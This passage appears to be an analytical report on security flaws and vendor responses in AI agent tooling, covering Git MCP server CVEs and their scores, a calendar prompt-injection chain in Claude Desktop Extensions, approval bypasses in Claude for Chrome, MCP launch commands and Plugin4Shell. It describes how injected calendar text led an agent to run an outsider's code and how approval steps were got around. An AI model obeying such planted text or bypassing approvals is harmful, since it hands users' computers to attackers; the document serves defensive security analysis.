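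Still, the June decision looks wrong, even given only what the report contained at the time. The server had a setting that was supposed to confine it to one repository but didn't, which is a defect even without a chain. The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability includes behaviour that allows a violation of an explicit security policy, and a restriction the user sets in the configuration is clearly such a policy. The case is less clear for the unchecked creation of repositories. That tool had no stated limit to violate, so its danger depended much more on what else the agent could do.

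That difference suggests a rule for triage. If a link defeats a restriction that the product claims to enforce, the triager can accept it without asking what it combines with. It's reasonable to wait for someone to show the combination when the link is a feature that only seems too generous, provided that the case is easy to reopen. Anthropic reopened this case 18 days after the second report. Cyata's timeline doesn't include a reason for either decision, and the third flaw could destroy files without a second tool, so it isn't clear which part of that report changed the decision.

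The rejection also led Cyata to find a third flaw and a much worse outcome, so in a sense Anthropic got a better report by turning down the first. But that depended on Cyata's persistence. A researcher with less time might have stopped once the first report was marked "informative", and the restriction would have kept failing with nobody assigned to fix it.

Triage accounts for less than half of the delay. Anthropic took 78 days to accept the report, and another 98 passed before the CVEs came out. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025), the maintainers made part of the repair sooner, removing the tool for creating repositories in version 2025.9.25. The version numbers are dates, so this release probably came about two weeks after acceptance. (SiliconANGLE describes the removal as part of the December fixes.) In the twelve weeks between that release and the CVEs, people running an older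 version could not learn from a CVE why they should update.

### Medium and high at once

GitHub, the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) for these records, rated all three flaws medium under version 4.0 of CVSS. GitLab, which keeps its own database of flaws in open-source packages, used version 3.1 and rated all three high in its entries *CVE-2025-68143* (2025), *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) and *CVE-2025-68145* (2025). The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) also used version 3.1 and rated two of them high and the other critical. GCVE's copies of the records, including its *CVE-2025-68145* (2025), contain two of NVD's scores, and the monitoring service Intruder lists the third.

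| Flaw | GitHub, version 4.0 | GitLab, version 3.1 | NVD, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68143, unchecked creation of repositories | 6.5, medium | 8.8, high | 8.8, high |
| CVE-2025-68144, unchecked text passed to Git | 6.3, medium | 7.1, high | 7.1, high |
| CVE-2025-68145, ignored restriction | 6.4, medium | 8.1, high | 9.1, critical |

A team that put off fixing anything rated medium or lower would therefore have delayed all three fixes under version 4.0 and none under version 3.1. Cyata told SiliconANGLE that the gap reflects GitHub's move to version 4.0, which scores in finer detail. The vectors allow a more exact explanation.

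Take the unchecked creation of repositories. Both versions' analysts agreed that the attacker works over the network, faces low complexity and needs no account, and that the user plays some part. They also agreed that confidentiality, integrity and availability could all suffer badly. Under version 3.1, with scope unchanged, the arithmetic is:

ISS = 1 − (1 − 0.56)³ = 0.9148

Impact = 6.42 × 0.9148 = 5.873

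Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.835

Base score = 5.873 + 2.835 = 8.71, which rounds up to 8.8

The disagreement is about where the harm occurs. In version 4.0, the analyst rates the three impacts once for the vulnerable system and once for what FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification calls subsequent systems. GitHub rated all three impacts "none" for the vulnerable system and "high" for subsequent systems. GitHub presumably reasoned that the Git server holds nothing worth stealing and that everything an attacker could damage is elsewhere on the computer.

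Version 4.0 gives much less weight to harm of that second kind. If the three "high" ratings move to the vulnerable system and everything else stays the same, the version 4.0 score is 8.7, almost the same as the version 3.1 score. Nearly the whole gap therefore comes from GitHub's judgement about which system is harmed, not from version 4.0's finer detail in itself.

Under version 3.1, the same judgement would have raised the score because it counts as a change of scope. The formula then gives 9.6 for the creation of repositories, 8.2 for the unchecked text and 9.3 for the ignored restriction. Two analysts could therefore agree on every fact about the first flaw, including that the damage happens outside the server, yet one could publish 6.5 and the other 9.6.

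An MCP server is usually a go-between that holds little data of its own but can access a great deal of other people's. On GitHub's reading, flaws in such servers will tend to score lower than flaws in the systems behind them, even when the user loses just as much. That reading fits FIRST's definitions, but a medium rating is hard to defend for a flaw that lets a stranger's text reach files across a programmer's computer. GitLab's "high" rating is closer to what the user stood to lose.

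User interaction also affected the scores. Tenable's *CVSSv4 is Coming* describes passive interaction in version 4.0 as something the user does without a conscious decision, such as a routine login. That fits a programmer who asks an agent to look at a project, and GitHub chose it for all three flaws. NVD used version 3.1, which has no option between "none" and "required". It chose "required" for two of the flaws and "none" for the ignored restriction, although an attacker would exploit all three by the same kind of prompt injection. The choice between "none" and "required" accounts for the full point between GitLab's 8.1 and NVD's 9.1, as it did for the difference between the two SearchLeak scores.

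The scoring version doesn't always change the severity label. A fourth flaw in the same server, CVE-2026-27735, is medium under both, at 6.5 in version 3 and 6.4 in version 4.0, according to *CVE-2026-27735* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2630* (2026) shows that this flaw has the same version 4.0 vector as the ignored restriction, so their version 4.0 scores are equal. Under version 3, analysts scored the ignored restriction higher, at 8.1 or 9.1.

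According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025), NVD added its critical score on 14 April 2026. For almost four months before that, a team using only the official record to decide what to patch would have seen the flaw rated medium, although GitLab's database had rated it high within days.

None of these scores covers the Git server combined with a tool that writes files, and the records don't mention the Filesystem server. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) says that a base score covers only a vulnerability's intrinsic characteristics, independent of its environment, and a second server is part of that environment. Under version 3.1, code execution on the user's computer scores 8.8 if the chain is treated as one event that requires user interaction and leaves scope unchanged. NVD and GitLab gave the same 8.8 to the creation of repositories alone. An empty repository in the wrong folder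 does little damage, so they seem to have scored that flaw by what it could lead to. CISA judged the technical impact of all three flaws "partial", which suggests that it assessed them without the second server.

Nobody has reported a real attack. TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws* found no evidence of exploitation, and CISA recorded none in December 2025. GCVE's records also include estimates from EPSS, a statistical model of how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. In October 2026, the estimates were about 8% for the flaw in creating repositories and 7% for the ignored restriction, both higher than for roughly 94% of all CVEs.

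### Who owned the combination

Yarden Porat, a researcher at Cyata, told The Register that each MCP server might look safe on its own, but that Git and Filesystem together made a "toxic combination". Briefly's *Anthropic quietly fixed flaws in its Git MCP server* includes these remarks and quotes Porat's prediction that such combinations will multiply as organisations connect more tools.

The prediction is plausible, and there is theory about why safe parts can combine unsafely. But this case is weaker evidence for it than the phrase suggests, because the Git server was not safe in isolation. It did not enforce its own restriction and could destroy files on its own. Red Hat's *MCP security* also describes separate flaws in the Filesystem server, known as EscapeRoute, that let attackers get past its limits on file access. Combining the two servers added code execution, but the Git server already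 needed repair.

Anthropic was clearly responsible for the flaws themselves, because it maintained the code that lacked the checks, and no user could have added them. Responsibility for the combination of the two servers is harder to assign. Anthropic published both, so it could have foreseen that people would run them together and tested them that way. It also knew, or could easily have found out, that Git runs programs named in a repository's settings, which few users would think of when selecting both servers from a list of tools. But only users knew which servers they had installed.

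The argument that users chose the combination works best for people who installed both servers. It works less well for those who added the Git server to a code editor whose agent could already write files. They installed one thing. The editor's maker, as integrator, had supplied the other half, and it was in a good position to ask what an added Git server would make possible. (Claude Desktop Extensions raise the same question about how much a user's choice of tools excuses the companies that supply them.)

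Anthropic addressed the flaws individually. The server now checks that a requested repository lies inside the permitted one, and it rejects text that Git might read as an option. The maintainers also removed the tool for creating repositories, reasoning that the server is meant for repositories that already exist. This third change did the most to prevent the combined attack, because it removed the tool that Cyata had paired with file writing. It was also the simplest kind of repair, since it required no new checks. GitLab credits the fix to a contributor who goes by 0dd.

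The fixes don't stop a user from running the Git server beside one that writes files, and they probably shouldn't, since a coding agent needs to use Git and write files. Even after the fixes, Cyata advised auditing which servers run together. SiliconANGLE passes on the recommendation to judge an agent's permissions as a whole instead of tool by tool, which, like the audit, is left to the deployer.

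The December fixes didn't add every missing check either. The fourth flaw, which the maintainers fixed in version 2026.1.14, was in the tool that selects files to record in a repository's history. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026) explains that the tool didn't verify that those files were inside the repository, so sensitive ones could have left the computer when the user later published their changes. This was the same sort of mistake as two of the first three, in another tool in the same small program.

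The documentation has improved more slowly than the code. In January 2026 the package page, PyPI's *mcp-server-git*, described the server as in early development and gave no warning about untrusted content. A later copy of the instructions, Glama's *git MCP server*, tells users to set the restriction whenever the agent handles content they don't fully trust, and says that without it the server can read and change any repository it can access. Yet some of the sample settings for two popular code editors on the same page omit the restriction. Neither page's instructions mention running the server alongside one that writes files.

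Responsibility for any such warning may also have moved to the Linux Foundation's projects. NVD now lists the reference servers under those projects, and SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-68143* names the projects as the maintainer.

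## Claude Desktop Extensions and Claude for Chrome: risks that depend on the user's choices

The Git server lacked checks that Anthropic could add, regardless of what else users had installed. In February 2026, a dispute began over an attack chain in which nobody identified a coding error. Each tool worked as its maker intended, but using two together created the danger. Anthropic declined to change anything, saying that users had chosen both tools and allowed them to run.

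### A calendar entry and a tool that runs commands

Claude Desktop is Anthropic's program for using its Claude models on a personal computer. Desktop Extensions are MCP servers that a user can add to it with one click from Anthropic's marketplace. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, a report from a browser security company, points out that, unlike the browser extensions they resemble, Desktop Extensions run without a sandbox, an enclosure with no direct access to the rest of the computer. They can read files, use stored credentials and run commands. LayerX calls this "full system privileges". Geordie AI's *Claude Desktop Extensions RCE Vulnerability* says, more exactly, that an extension has the privileges of the user's account.

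LayerX showed that text from a low-risk source, Google Calendar, could lead Claude to use a high-risk tool that runs commands. An outsider can put text in a user's calendar by sending an invitation. When the user asked Claude to check recent events and deal with them, Claude treated the text of an entry as a task and ran an outsider's code. LayerX counted 50 extensions and more than 10,000 active users as affected, but didn't estimate how many of those users had both a calendar tool and one that runs commands. It scored the issue 10 out of 10. Nobody assigned a CVE, so there was no official score to compare with LayerX's.

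The calendar entry was the untrusted instruction in this chain, and the command tool was the over-broad permission. The attacker didn't need a window that loads images to steal data, because someone who can run code on a computer can already take what is on it. The dispute is over the approval step.

Anthropic told LayerX that the issue "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. Anthropic described the connection between Claude Desktop and MCP servers as a local development tool, for which users configure the servers and grant the permissions. Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Anthropic Claude Extensions Can Lead to RCE in Google Calendar* reports that a spokesperson also said the user's configuration choices and the system's existing controls define the security boundary. The Decoder's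 *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth* reports that, according to LayerX, Anthropic also declined a fix because it intended Claude to combine extensions freely and a fix would have made Claude less useful.

LayerX wrote that no confirmation prompt appeared during the attack. Anthropic's spokesperson told Infosecurity Magazine that the victim must have "granted permission to run them without prompts". Both statements can be true if the user had given a standing permission earlier, which LayerX's report doesn't mention. If Claude Desktop asks before using a tool until the user tells it to stop asking, the user had a chance to break the chain before the day of the attack. The approval step worked when the user answered it, but the permission also applied later, in situations the user hadn't thought about.

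### Consent to each tool or to the pair

Geordie AI, which writes about governing AI agents, makes the best case for Anthropic. Claude Desktop could not run code as installed. It came with a calendar connector, but the user had to enable it and sign in to Google. The user also had to install the tool that runs commands separately, grant permissions to both, and then ask Claude to act on what it found in the calendar. Someone who adds a tool for running commands knows roughly what it does, as does a programmer who installs an extension for a code editor. Software that people install on their own computers has always been able to run commands, and nobody gives an operating system a severity score of 10 for allowing this.

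Geordie AI also considers three possible fixes. Anthropic could stop Claude from chaining tools, which would remove the reason for having an agent. It could separate tools by privilege, which would break legitimate work that starts from outside data. Or it could prevent prompt injection, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

Critics argue first that a one-click installation from the vendor's own catalogue suggests the vendor has reviewed the product and considers it reasonable to use. Few people would expect a command tool from that catalogue to become dangerous when used alongside a calendar. Claude Desktop also had no fixed rule to stop text from one tool from steering another, so an outsider's calendar entry could have the same effect as the user's own words. Users agreed separately to let Claude read their calendar and to let it run commands, but no one asked them whether the calendar's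 contents could determine which commands to run.

LayerX and Anthropic disagree less than the headlines suggested. LayerX argued that data should not pass from a calendar to a command tool without explicit, informed consent "at minimum once", but it did not demand a prompt every time. Anthropic's position also rests on consent given once. They disagree about whether permitting each tool separately also permits using the two together.

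In most cases, users' choice of tools doesn't make them responsible for the attack. The user selected the tools, but Claude decided to combine them for a task that didn't require it. A person asked to deal with some calendar events would move meetings around, but Claude ran code instead. Anthropic, as the integrator, was the only party that could add a check at that point. Users could have avoided the attack by not having both tools, but many wouldn't have seen a reason to do so without knowing how a language model handles outside text.

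The reply about the threat model is a stronger answer to the claim that this was an ordinary vulnerability. The CVE Program's definition requires a violation of a security policy, and Anthropic had never promised to keep calendar text away from other tools. In the Git server, by contrast, a restriction the user had set didn't work. A vendor can reasonably ask to see a real attack before it treats a permissive feature as a flaw. But LayerX had shown one, so Anthropic should have given the report more than a refusal, even if the right response was a new safeguard rather than a patch.

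### The argument over defaults

In *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026), CSO Online asked security chiefs and analysts whether vendors should ship products that are already safe or customers should make them safe. Anthropic spokesperson Jennifer Martinez said users were responsible, and advised them to be as careful with MCP servers as with any third-party software.

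Roy Ben Alta, chief executive of the AI company Oakie.ai, largely agreed. Ben Alta said that agents are meant to chain actions, so the remedy is to control how organisations deploy them, as with any privileged software. Ben Alta still thought Anthropic should improve its permission boundaries.

Steven Eric Fisher, a former head of cybersecurity at Walmart, doubted that customers could do what this requires. Mature operating systems manage identities and privileges, but desktop agents don't, so a security team can restrict what surrounds the agent but not what happens inside it. He also partly excused Anthropic, because the industry has no common standard for such permissions, so any vendor would have to invent its own.

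Rock Lambros, who runs the security firm RockCyber, objected that Anthropic had already built a sandbox for Claude Code, its programming agent, and then shipped Desktop Extensions without one. This is the hardest objection for Anthropic to answer, because a company that has sandboxed one agent can't easily argue that agents have to work without a sandbox. Lambros said Desktop Extensions lacked a confirmation step between a harmless source and a privileged tool. Adding one would be a much smaller change than any of the three that Geordie AI considered and rejected, and Geordie AI itself advises organisations to include a human decision before an agent runs code.

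LayerX's comparison with competitors is less convincing. Its researcher Roy Paz told CSO Online that Copilot, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet ask permission before going beyond what the user requested, whereas Claude with Desktop Extensions may not. His colleague Eyal Arazi added that most rivals build their agents on a browser, which insulates them from the operating system. That difference is real, but an agent confined to a browser can't do the local work that people install a command tool to do, so LayerX is partly comparing products with different purposes. Frank Dickson of the research firm IDC blamed a young company moving into unfamiliar territory and told organisations to secure their browsers, which would have done little here because Claude Desktop isn't a browser.

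Udo Schneider of the security company Trend Micro gave The Decoder a rule of thumb much like Meta's. An agent should have at most two of four capabilities at a time: outside communication, sensitive data, untrusted content and long-term storage. Schneider had little objection to people exceeding the limit knowingly and in a controlled way, but thought many were combining capabilities "without rhyme or reason". If many people do choose their tools this way, an argument based on user choice is much weaker.

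The obvious remedy is to tell users which combinations of tools are risky. Geordie AI, though sympathetic to Anthropic, says customers need to see which combinations of servers create a risk and to control what passes between them. Claude Desktop has the list of installed tools, so it could warn users when they add a command tool alongside a source that strangers can write to. The warning would take little work to add and would bring the user's two separate permissions closer to informed consent. It might not work for long, since people stop reading warnings that appear often, but it would at least inform the person who supposedly accepted the risk.

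There is no public sign that Anthropic has sandboxed Desktop Extensions or made Claude Desktop separate trusted sources from untrusted ones. Paz expected such a change to take weeks and require a full redesign. By November 2026, The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) described Claude Desktop as able to run commands itself, and reported another weak approval step in a feature that Anthropic reportedly plans to retire. The argument that users had to add the dangerous component themselves was strong in February, but it is weaker for a program that can already run commands.

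### Testing the 10

Paz told Infosecurity Magazine that the 10 came from versions 3.0 and 4.0 of CVSS. In version 3, the formula reaches 10 only if the attacker works over the network, faces low complexity, needs no account and no user interaction, and changes the scope. With all three impacts high, ISS is 0.9148, as for the Git server's creation of repositories, and exploitability is 3.887, as for EchoLeak. The rest of the arithmetic is:

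Impact = 7.52 × (0.9148 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.9148 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 6.048

Base score = 1.08 × (6.048 + 3.887) = 10.73, which the formula caps at 10

Three of those judgements are open to challenge. Changing them gives:

| User interaction | Complexity | Scope | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Low | Changed | 10.0, critical (LayerX's score) |
| Required | Low | Changed | 9.6, critical |
| Required | High | Changed | 8.3, high |
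| Required | Low | Unchanged | 8.8, high |
| Required | High | Unchanged | 7.5, high |

The user interaction score for the calendar attack is a close call, but "Required" seems the better choice. The user had to ask Claude to act on the events, not merely report them, though this is an ordinary request to make of an assistant. The attack needed more interaction than EchoLeak, which Microsoft and NVD scored as needing none, although the employee had to ask Copilot a question. Geordie AI contrasts the calendar attack with Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a widely used software library that did merit a 10, since an attacker could gain control by sending a request, without any action by a user.

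Whether the combination of tools counts as complexity depends on the version of CVSS. Under version 3.0, analysts could count necessary configuration settings as part of complexity, which supports a score of 8.3. Under version 3.1, they instead assume that the product is already in the configuration the attack needs, as long as that configuration is reasonable. Connecting both a calendar and a command tool surely is, since Anthropic offered ways to do it, so complexity stays low. Version 4.0 gives configuration its own metric, called attack requirements. Tenable's example is a file-transfer program that attackers can exploit only when someone has enabled a protocol that is off by default. The calendar connector was also off by default, so an analyst using version 4.0 would have good reason to mark the requirement as present, which normally lowers the score. Paz's 10 is therefore hardest to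 defend under versions 3.0 and 4.0, the two that Paz cited.

LayerX's own argument weakens its case for scoring Scope as changed. Scope changes when an attack crosses from one security authority to another, as when code escapes from a sandbox, and LayerX's main complaint is that there was no sandbox. If the operating system lets Claude Desktop and its extensions do anything the user can do, an attacker who takes over Claude gains the same powers without crossing a boundary on the computer. An analyst could reply that the text came from a calendar under Google's control, but the attack did not harm Google's systems.

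With user interaction required, low attack complexity and unchanged scope, the score is 8.8. Geordie AI proposed 7.6 to 8.0 and called that range "Critical/High", though in CVSS it is only high. It published no vector, and no version 3 vector produces a score in that range if the attack comes over the network, needs no account and has a high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Treating the attack as local gives 7.8, the usual score for a malicious document that the victim opens. "Network" fits better because a program on the victim's computer fetches the text by itself, although the text, like such a document, does nothing until the program reads it.

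All of these scores are high or critical, so the dispute over the 10 affected the headlines more than it would affect a security team's priorities. Nobody made a serious case that running an outsider's code was a medium-severity problem. Anthropic didn't score the issue.

### Claude for Chrome and the choice of setting

Claude for Chrome, which Anthropic now calls Claude in Chrome, is a browser extension that reads pages, clicks and types for the user in accounts where the user is already signed in. In July 2026 Manifold Security published a weakness that let an outsider complete the step meant to confirm the user's intent, without the user. In the default mode at the time, Claude still asked for approval before it read any private data, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that Manifold scored the flaw 7.7 in that mode. Users could also switch to "Act without asking", which removed this last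 approval, and Manifold scored the same flaw 9.6 in that mode.

Changing one setting raised the score by 1.9 points. If Manifold used CVSS 3.1, the missing approval explains at most 1.2 of those points, and Manifold must have raised another metric too, perhaps because an attack that nobody has to approve can do more damage.

Anthropic acknowledged Manifold's report within a day and did not tell Manifold that the flaw was outside its threat model. It then closed the report because an earlier one, from LayerX, already covered the underlying problem, which Anthropic said "remains open pending a complete fix". LayerX found that Anthropic's first fix was only partial. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic marked its internal report as resolved before 9 June, yet the July release still contained the code that Manifold had flagged. By 14 July there was no CVE, advisory or public response. TechRadar's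 *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript* (2026) gives the same account five days later.

Manifold's second report described a weakness that no outsider could reach at the time, but that could remove the remaining approval if another flaw exposed it. Anthropic closed the report as informative, reasoning that only the extension itself used the feature, for tasks the user had already told it to run unattended. As in the calendar dispute, Anthropic relied on an earlier choice by the user. It had a better case this time, since nobody had shown a way to reach the weakness. But minor flaws like this one turn up in chains, and it is safest to repair them before the rest of the chain exists.

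Manifold published both scores. Anyone who wants a single score has to choose which setting it assumes. Scoring the default setting reflects what people get if they change nothing, and it rewards vendors for choosing a careful default. If every rating assumed the most permissive mode, a vendor that asks for approval by default would score no better than one that never asks.

CVSS nevertheless favours scoring the permissive setting. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* says that a base score assumes "the reasonable worst case impact across different deployed environments". Under the rule on configurations, the score therefore depends on whether acting without approval is a reasonable way to run the product. Anthropic could object to the 9.6 because approval is a security feature, and switching one off is a standard example of an unreasonable configuration, as is using a setting that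 the vendor says nobody should ever use. But the mode is one of three in an ordinary menu. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, which now calls the mode "Skip all approvals", warns customers to use it only when they "completely trust" everything involved in the task. Attaching a condition to the setting implies that Anthropic expects some customers to use it. The base score should therefore be 9.6, with the 7.7 published beside it for everyone who kept the default.

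In August 2026 Anthropic also changed the default mode to "Automatically approve" when it moved the extension's side panel to a new version. Manifold based its 7.7 score on the assumption that a person would review a request and might refuse it. Under the new default, software does most of this review, so neither of Manifold's scores describes these users' situation.

### From human approval to a classifier

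In the new mode, a separate check compares what Claude is about to do with what the user asked for and blocks any action that doesn't match. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* adds that Claude still asks before certain costly or irreversible actions, such as purchases. Users can go back to approving everything themselves.

This may well be safer than the old default for most people, because users who approve dozens of actions in an afternoon tend to stop checking them carefully, and a classifier doesn't have that problem. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports tests in which professional attackers supplied hostile web content. With no other safeguards, attacks that reached the model succeeded 17.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, and 3.8% of the time against Opus 5. After Anthropic added its screening of incoming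 content and the check on actions, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% did against Fable 5, all of them in low-severity scenarios.

These results also bear on the calendar dispute. In February, Geordie AI could say that no robust defences against prompt injection existed, which left Anthropic without a fix that preserved the product. Six months later, Anthropic was shipping a check that lets an agent chain actions but tests each one against the user's request. In principle, the same idea would catch a calendar entry that leads to running code. It would work less well if a user asked Claude to deal with whatever is in the calendar, because the request would be too vague to test each action against.

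The check also assumes that the request came from the user. Anthropic tested hostile text in web content, whereas Manifold's finding was about how the user's intent is confirmed. A low attack success rate in Anthropic's tests therefore doesn't show that the flaw is gone. Neither August announcement mentions Manifold.

### What a permissive mode leaves with the vendor

Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* tells users, "You remain responsible for all browser actions taken by Claude performed on your behalf." The list that follows includes messages, purchases and any data that Claude reads or changes. Whatever the statement's legal effect, it shows that Anthropic considers the user responsible.

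It is fair to hold the user responsible for some losses. A person who switches off approvals has been told that nothing will check Claude's actions, and gets a faster assistant in return. If Claude then misreads a page and sends a clumsy message to a client, the user took that risk knowingly. But that risk concerns how Claude carries out the user's tasks. Users wouldn't learn from the warning about a flaw in the step that establishes whether they asked for anything, and they can't repair it. An action that the user never requested is also hardly one performed "on your behalf". Anthropic therefore stays responsible for that flaw in every mode. The permissive setting makes the loss larger, and the user shares responsibility for at most that increase.

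Anthropic limits how much protection a user can waive. According to its permissions guide, Claude needs explicit permission in every mode before it permanently deletes anything, grants an authorisation, changes permission settings or enters sensitive information into a website. Claude Desktop could likewise have required explicit permission before running code at the prompting of outside text, whatever standing permissions the user had given.

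Johann Rehberger documented more than two dozen vulnerabilities in AI coding assistants in August 2025. Some vendors fixed their flaws quickly and assigned CVEs, while others were slow or did nothing. Rehberger argues that vendors across the industry are coming to treat insecure designs as normal while shifting responsibility to users. Anthropic's record only partly fits this trend. It refused to fix the calendar flaw, but it accepted responsibility for fixing the first Chrome problem and has put real work into the check on actions.

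Anthropic promotes Claude in Chrome for use with internal dashboards and vendor portals through the customer's existing logins. One announcement describes Claude collecting invoices to build a budget. But on its safety page, Anthropic strongly advises against using the extension to access work accounts with sensitive company data, and suggests a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts. A company that uses the extension as the announcements suggest will often be ignoring the safety advice, so Anthropic can't fairly treat every resulting loss as the customer's own choice.

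## MCP's launch command and Git configuration files: weaknesses many products inherit

In the calendar dispute, Anthropic could say that users had combined the tools. In two other cases from 2026, software companies built the combinations, each around a component that worked as its makers intended. One component was Anthropic's official development kit for MCP, which other companies build into their products, and the other was Git, which coding agents run in the background. Many products had much the same weakness as a result, which raises the question of whether to change the component or repair every product built on it.

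### How MCP starts a local server

An MCP server can run on a remote computer or on the user's own. To use a local server, an agent must first start it with a command, which is a program's name plus some options. The agent's developer passes this command to Anthropic's kit, which runs it without checking what it does. The kit can detect whether the command started an MCP server only after running it.

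Running the launch command is harmless as long as the command comes from the computer's owner, who could run any program anyway. It becomes dangerous when a product accepts the command from someone else. In April 2026 OX Security, a company that sells software supply chain security, published a survey of products that did so. Its *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* sorts them into four groups. Some products let outsiders fill in the command on a settings page. Others filtered the commands too loosely. A third group hid the option from the settings page but left it active in the software behind the page. The last group was coding assistants, where prompt injection could change the assistant's own list of MCP servers.

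OX reported the behaviour to Anthropic on 7 January 2026. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that quotes OX's full report, Anthropic called it "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" (stdio is the channel between an agent and a local server). Anthropic considered the design a secure default and held that developers were responsible for checking the input. It later changed its security policy to say that developers should use such connections "with caution", but it did not change the code.

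ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes a different answer, in which Anthropic denied that the vulnerability was valid because the user must first approve "the file change". That answer fits a coding agent such as Claude Code, which requests approval before it edits its list of servers, but not the kit, which has no approval step. When a stranger fills in a settings page, the computer's owner hasn't approved anything. Anthropic was an integrator for Claude Code and a component maker for the kit, and only the integrator can rely on a user's consent.

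The makers of libraries that sit between the kit and finished products gave similar answers. LangChain said that whoever writes the application must check input from untrusted sources, and FastMCP said it was following the MCP specification. OX names 13 products whose makers rejected its findings on one of three grounds: the product is meant to let users run code, the product only carries messages and its users must secure their own software, or the code runs in a sandbox. OX partly accepts the sandbox argument, since a sandbox can protect other people's data, but points out that an attacker could still use the computing power for free.

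### What the large numbers count

OX Security's headline figures were 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 servers. According to its *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, the downloads are of the MCP kits for Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust. But flyingpenguin takes a different breakdown from the full report: 73 million downloads of Anthropic's Python kit, 57 million of LiteLLM (a gateway to many language models) and 22 million of FastMCP. These total 152 million, and more than half are of products that Anthropic didn't make.

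Downloads can also outnumber installations, because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly. LiteLLM and FastMCP depend on Anthropic's kit, so installing either one can add to two of the counts. A downloaded product doesn't necessarily accept commands from strangers. The figure measures how widely developers use this software, but it is of little use for estimating how many people an attacker could harm.

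OX Security found 7,374 servers through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. "Server" here means a computer that offers a service over the internet, not an MCP server. OX's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* cites "7,000+ publicly accessible servers" and then "up to 200,000 vulnerable instances", without showing how OX reached the larger number. OX's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* gives that number as "200K+ exposed servers", which turns a maximum into a minimum. The figure of 7,374 is better supported, but a search engine can show only that a product is reachable, not that an attack on it would work. The best evidence covers fewer systems. OX ran commands on six live platforms and documented the weakness in 17 products, three of which it didn't name.

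### Seven coding agents and one habit of Git

The Git server for MCP was dangerous partly because Git can run programs named in a repository's settings. In September 2026, Manifold Security published eight flaws in seven coding agents, all stemming from this feature. The agents run Git when they open a folder to check which version of the project it contains. If an attacker prepared the folder, Git could run the attacker's program.

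The agent's ordinary code, rather than its language model, ran Git, so the attack needed no prompt injection. Git ran outside the sandbox and without an approval step, and in some agents it ran before the user had said whether to trust the folder. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) notes that the attack works only if the victim receives the repository as a complete folder of files, because the usual way of copying a project from a hosting service does not copy these settings.

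Four of the eight flaws were still open when Manifold published. The table combines accounts from The Hacker News and *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026), a programmer's blog post.

| Maker and agent | Response | State on 1 September 2026 | CVEs reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Codex | Published its own advisories, crediting three other research groups | Fixed | Three |
| goose (open source) | Accepted the report | Fixed | One, scored 7.0 |
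| Cursor | Closed the report as a duplicate | Fixed | None |
| Anthropic, Claude Code at startup | Closed the report as a duplicate | Fixed | None |
| Anthropic, Claude Code, second path | Closed the report as a duplicate of an internal ticket | Open | None |
| Alibaba, Qwen Code | Accepted the report | Open | None |
| xAI, Grok Build | Closed the report as a duplicate of one it had marked "informative" | Open | None |
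| Hermes Agent | Didn't assess the report after six contacts | Open | One |

Only xAI's answer amounts to a refusal. A duplicate report is one that someone else had already made, and the company can still fix the flaw, as Cursor and Anthropic did. Duplicates also show how easy the flaw was to find, since researchers working independently kept finding it.

Anthropic's threat model does cover the startup flaw. In a separate dispute, Anthropic told Adversa AI that a user who accepts the prompt to trust a folder consents to everything in the project's configuration. On that view, the user is responsible for code that runs after the prompt. Manifold's code ran before the prompt, so the user had not consented to anything.

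Microsoft fixed this mistake in its code editor VS Code in 2021 by running no Git operations until the user trusts the folder. Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, from April 2026, describes the mistake in Claude Code and compares it to the VS Code flaw. Anthropic had changed Claude Code in November 2025 to stop it running Git before the trust prompt, but Manifold found it doing so again in a release from June 2026. paddo thinks the later repair is weaker than Microsoft's because it removes dangerous settings separately at each place where Claude Code calls Git, so whoever adds a feature that uses Git has to remember to add the protection too.

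### Plugin4Shell, a check that four agents left out

On 17 September 2026 the security company AIR disclosed a flaw that was much harder to dispute. Coding agents install plugins from marketplaces, which can pin a plugin to one exact version of its code. The agent is then supposed to install only that version, which someone has reviewed. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore substitute other code, and the agent would install it without any action by the user.

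The vendors had promised a restriction that their agents didn't enforce. This is a defect by itself, like the Git server's failure to enforce its limit to one repository. Constantin (2026) reports in *Plugin4Shell* that Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed it by 21 September and that Microsoft hadn't. Google won't fix Gemini CLI because it is retiring the product. That may leave some users unprotected, but Google didn't claim the behaviour was intended.

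AIR sells its own plugin marketplace, so it has an interest in making other marketplaces look unsafe. It also calls Plugin4Shell the first supply chain vulnerability in the agent ecosystem, which is hard to reconcile with OX's report from five months earlier. But AIR's central claim is easy to test, and two of the four makers changed their products in response.

### Fixing the component or the products

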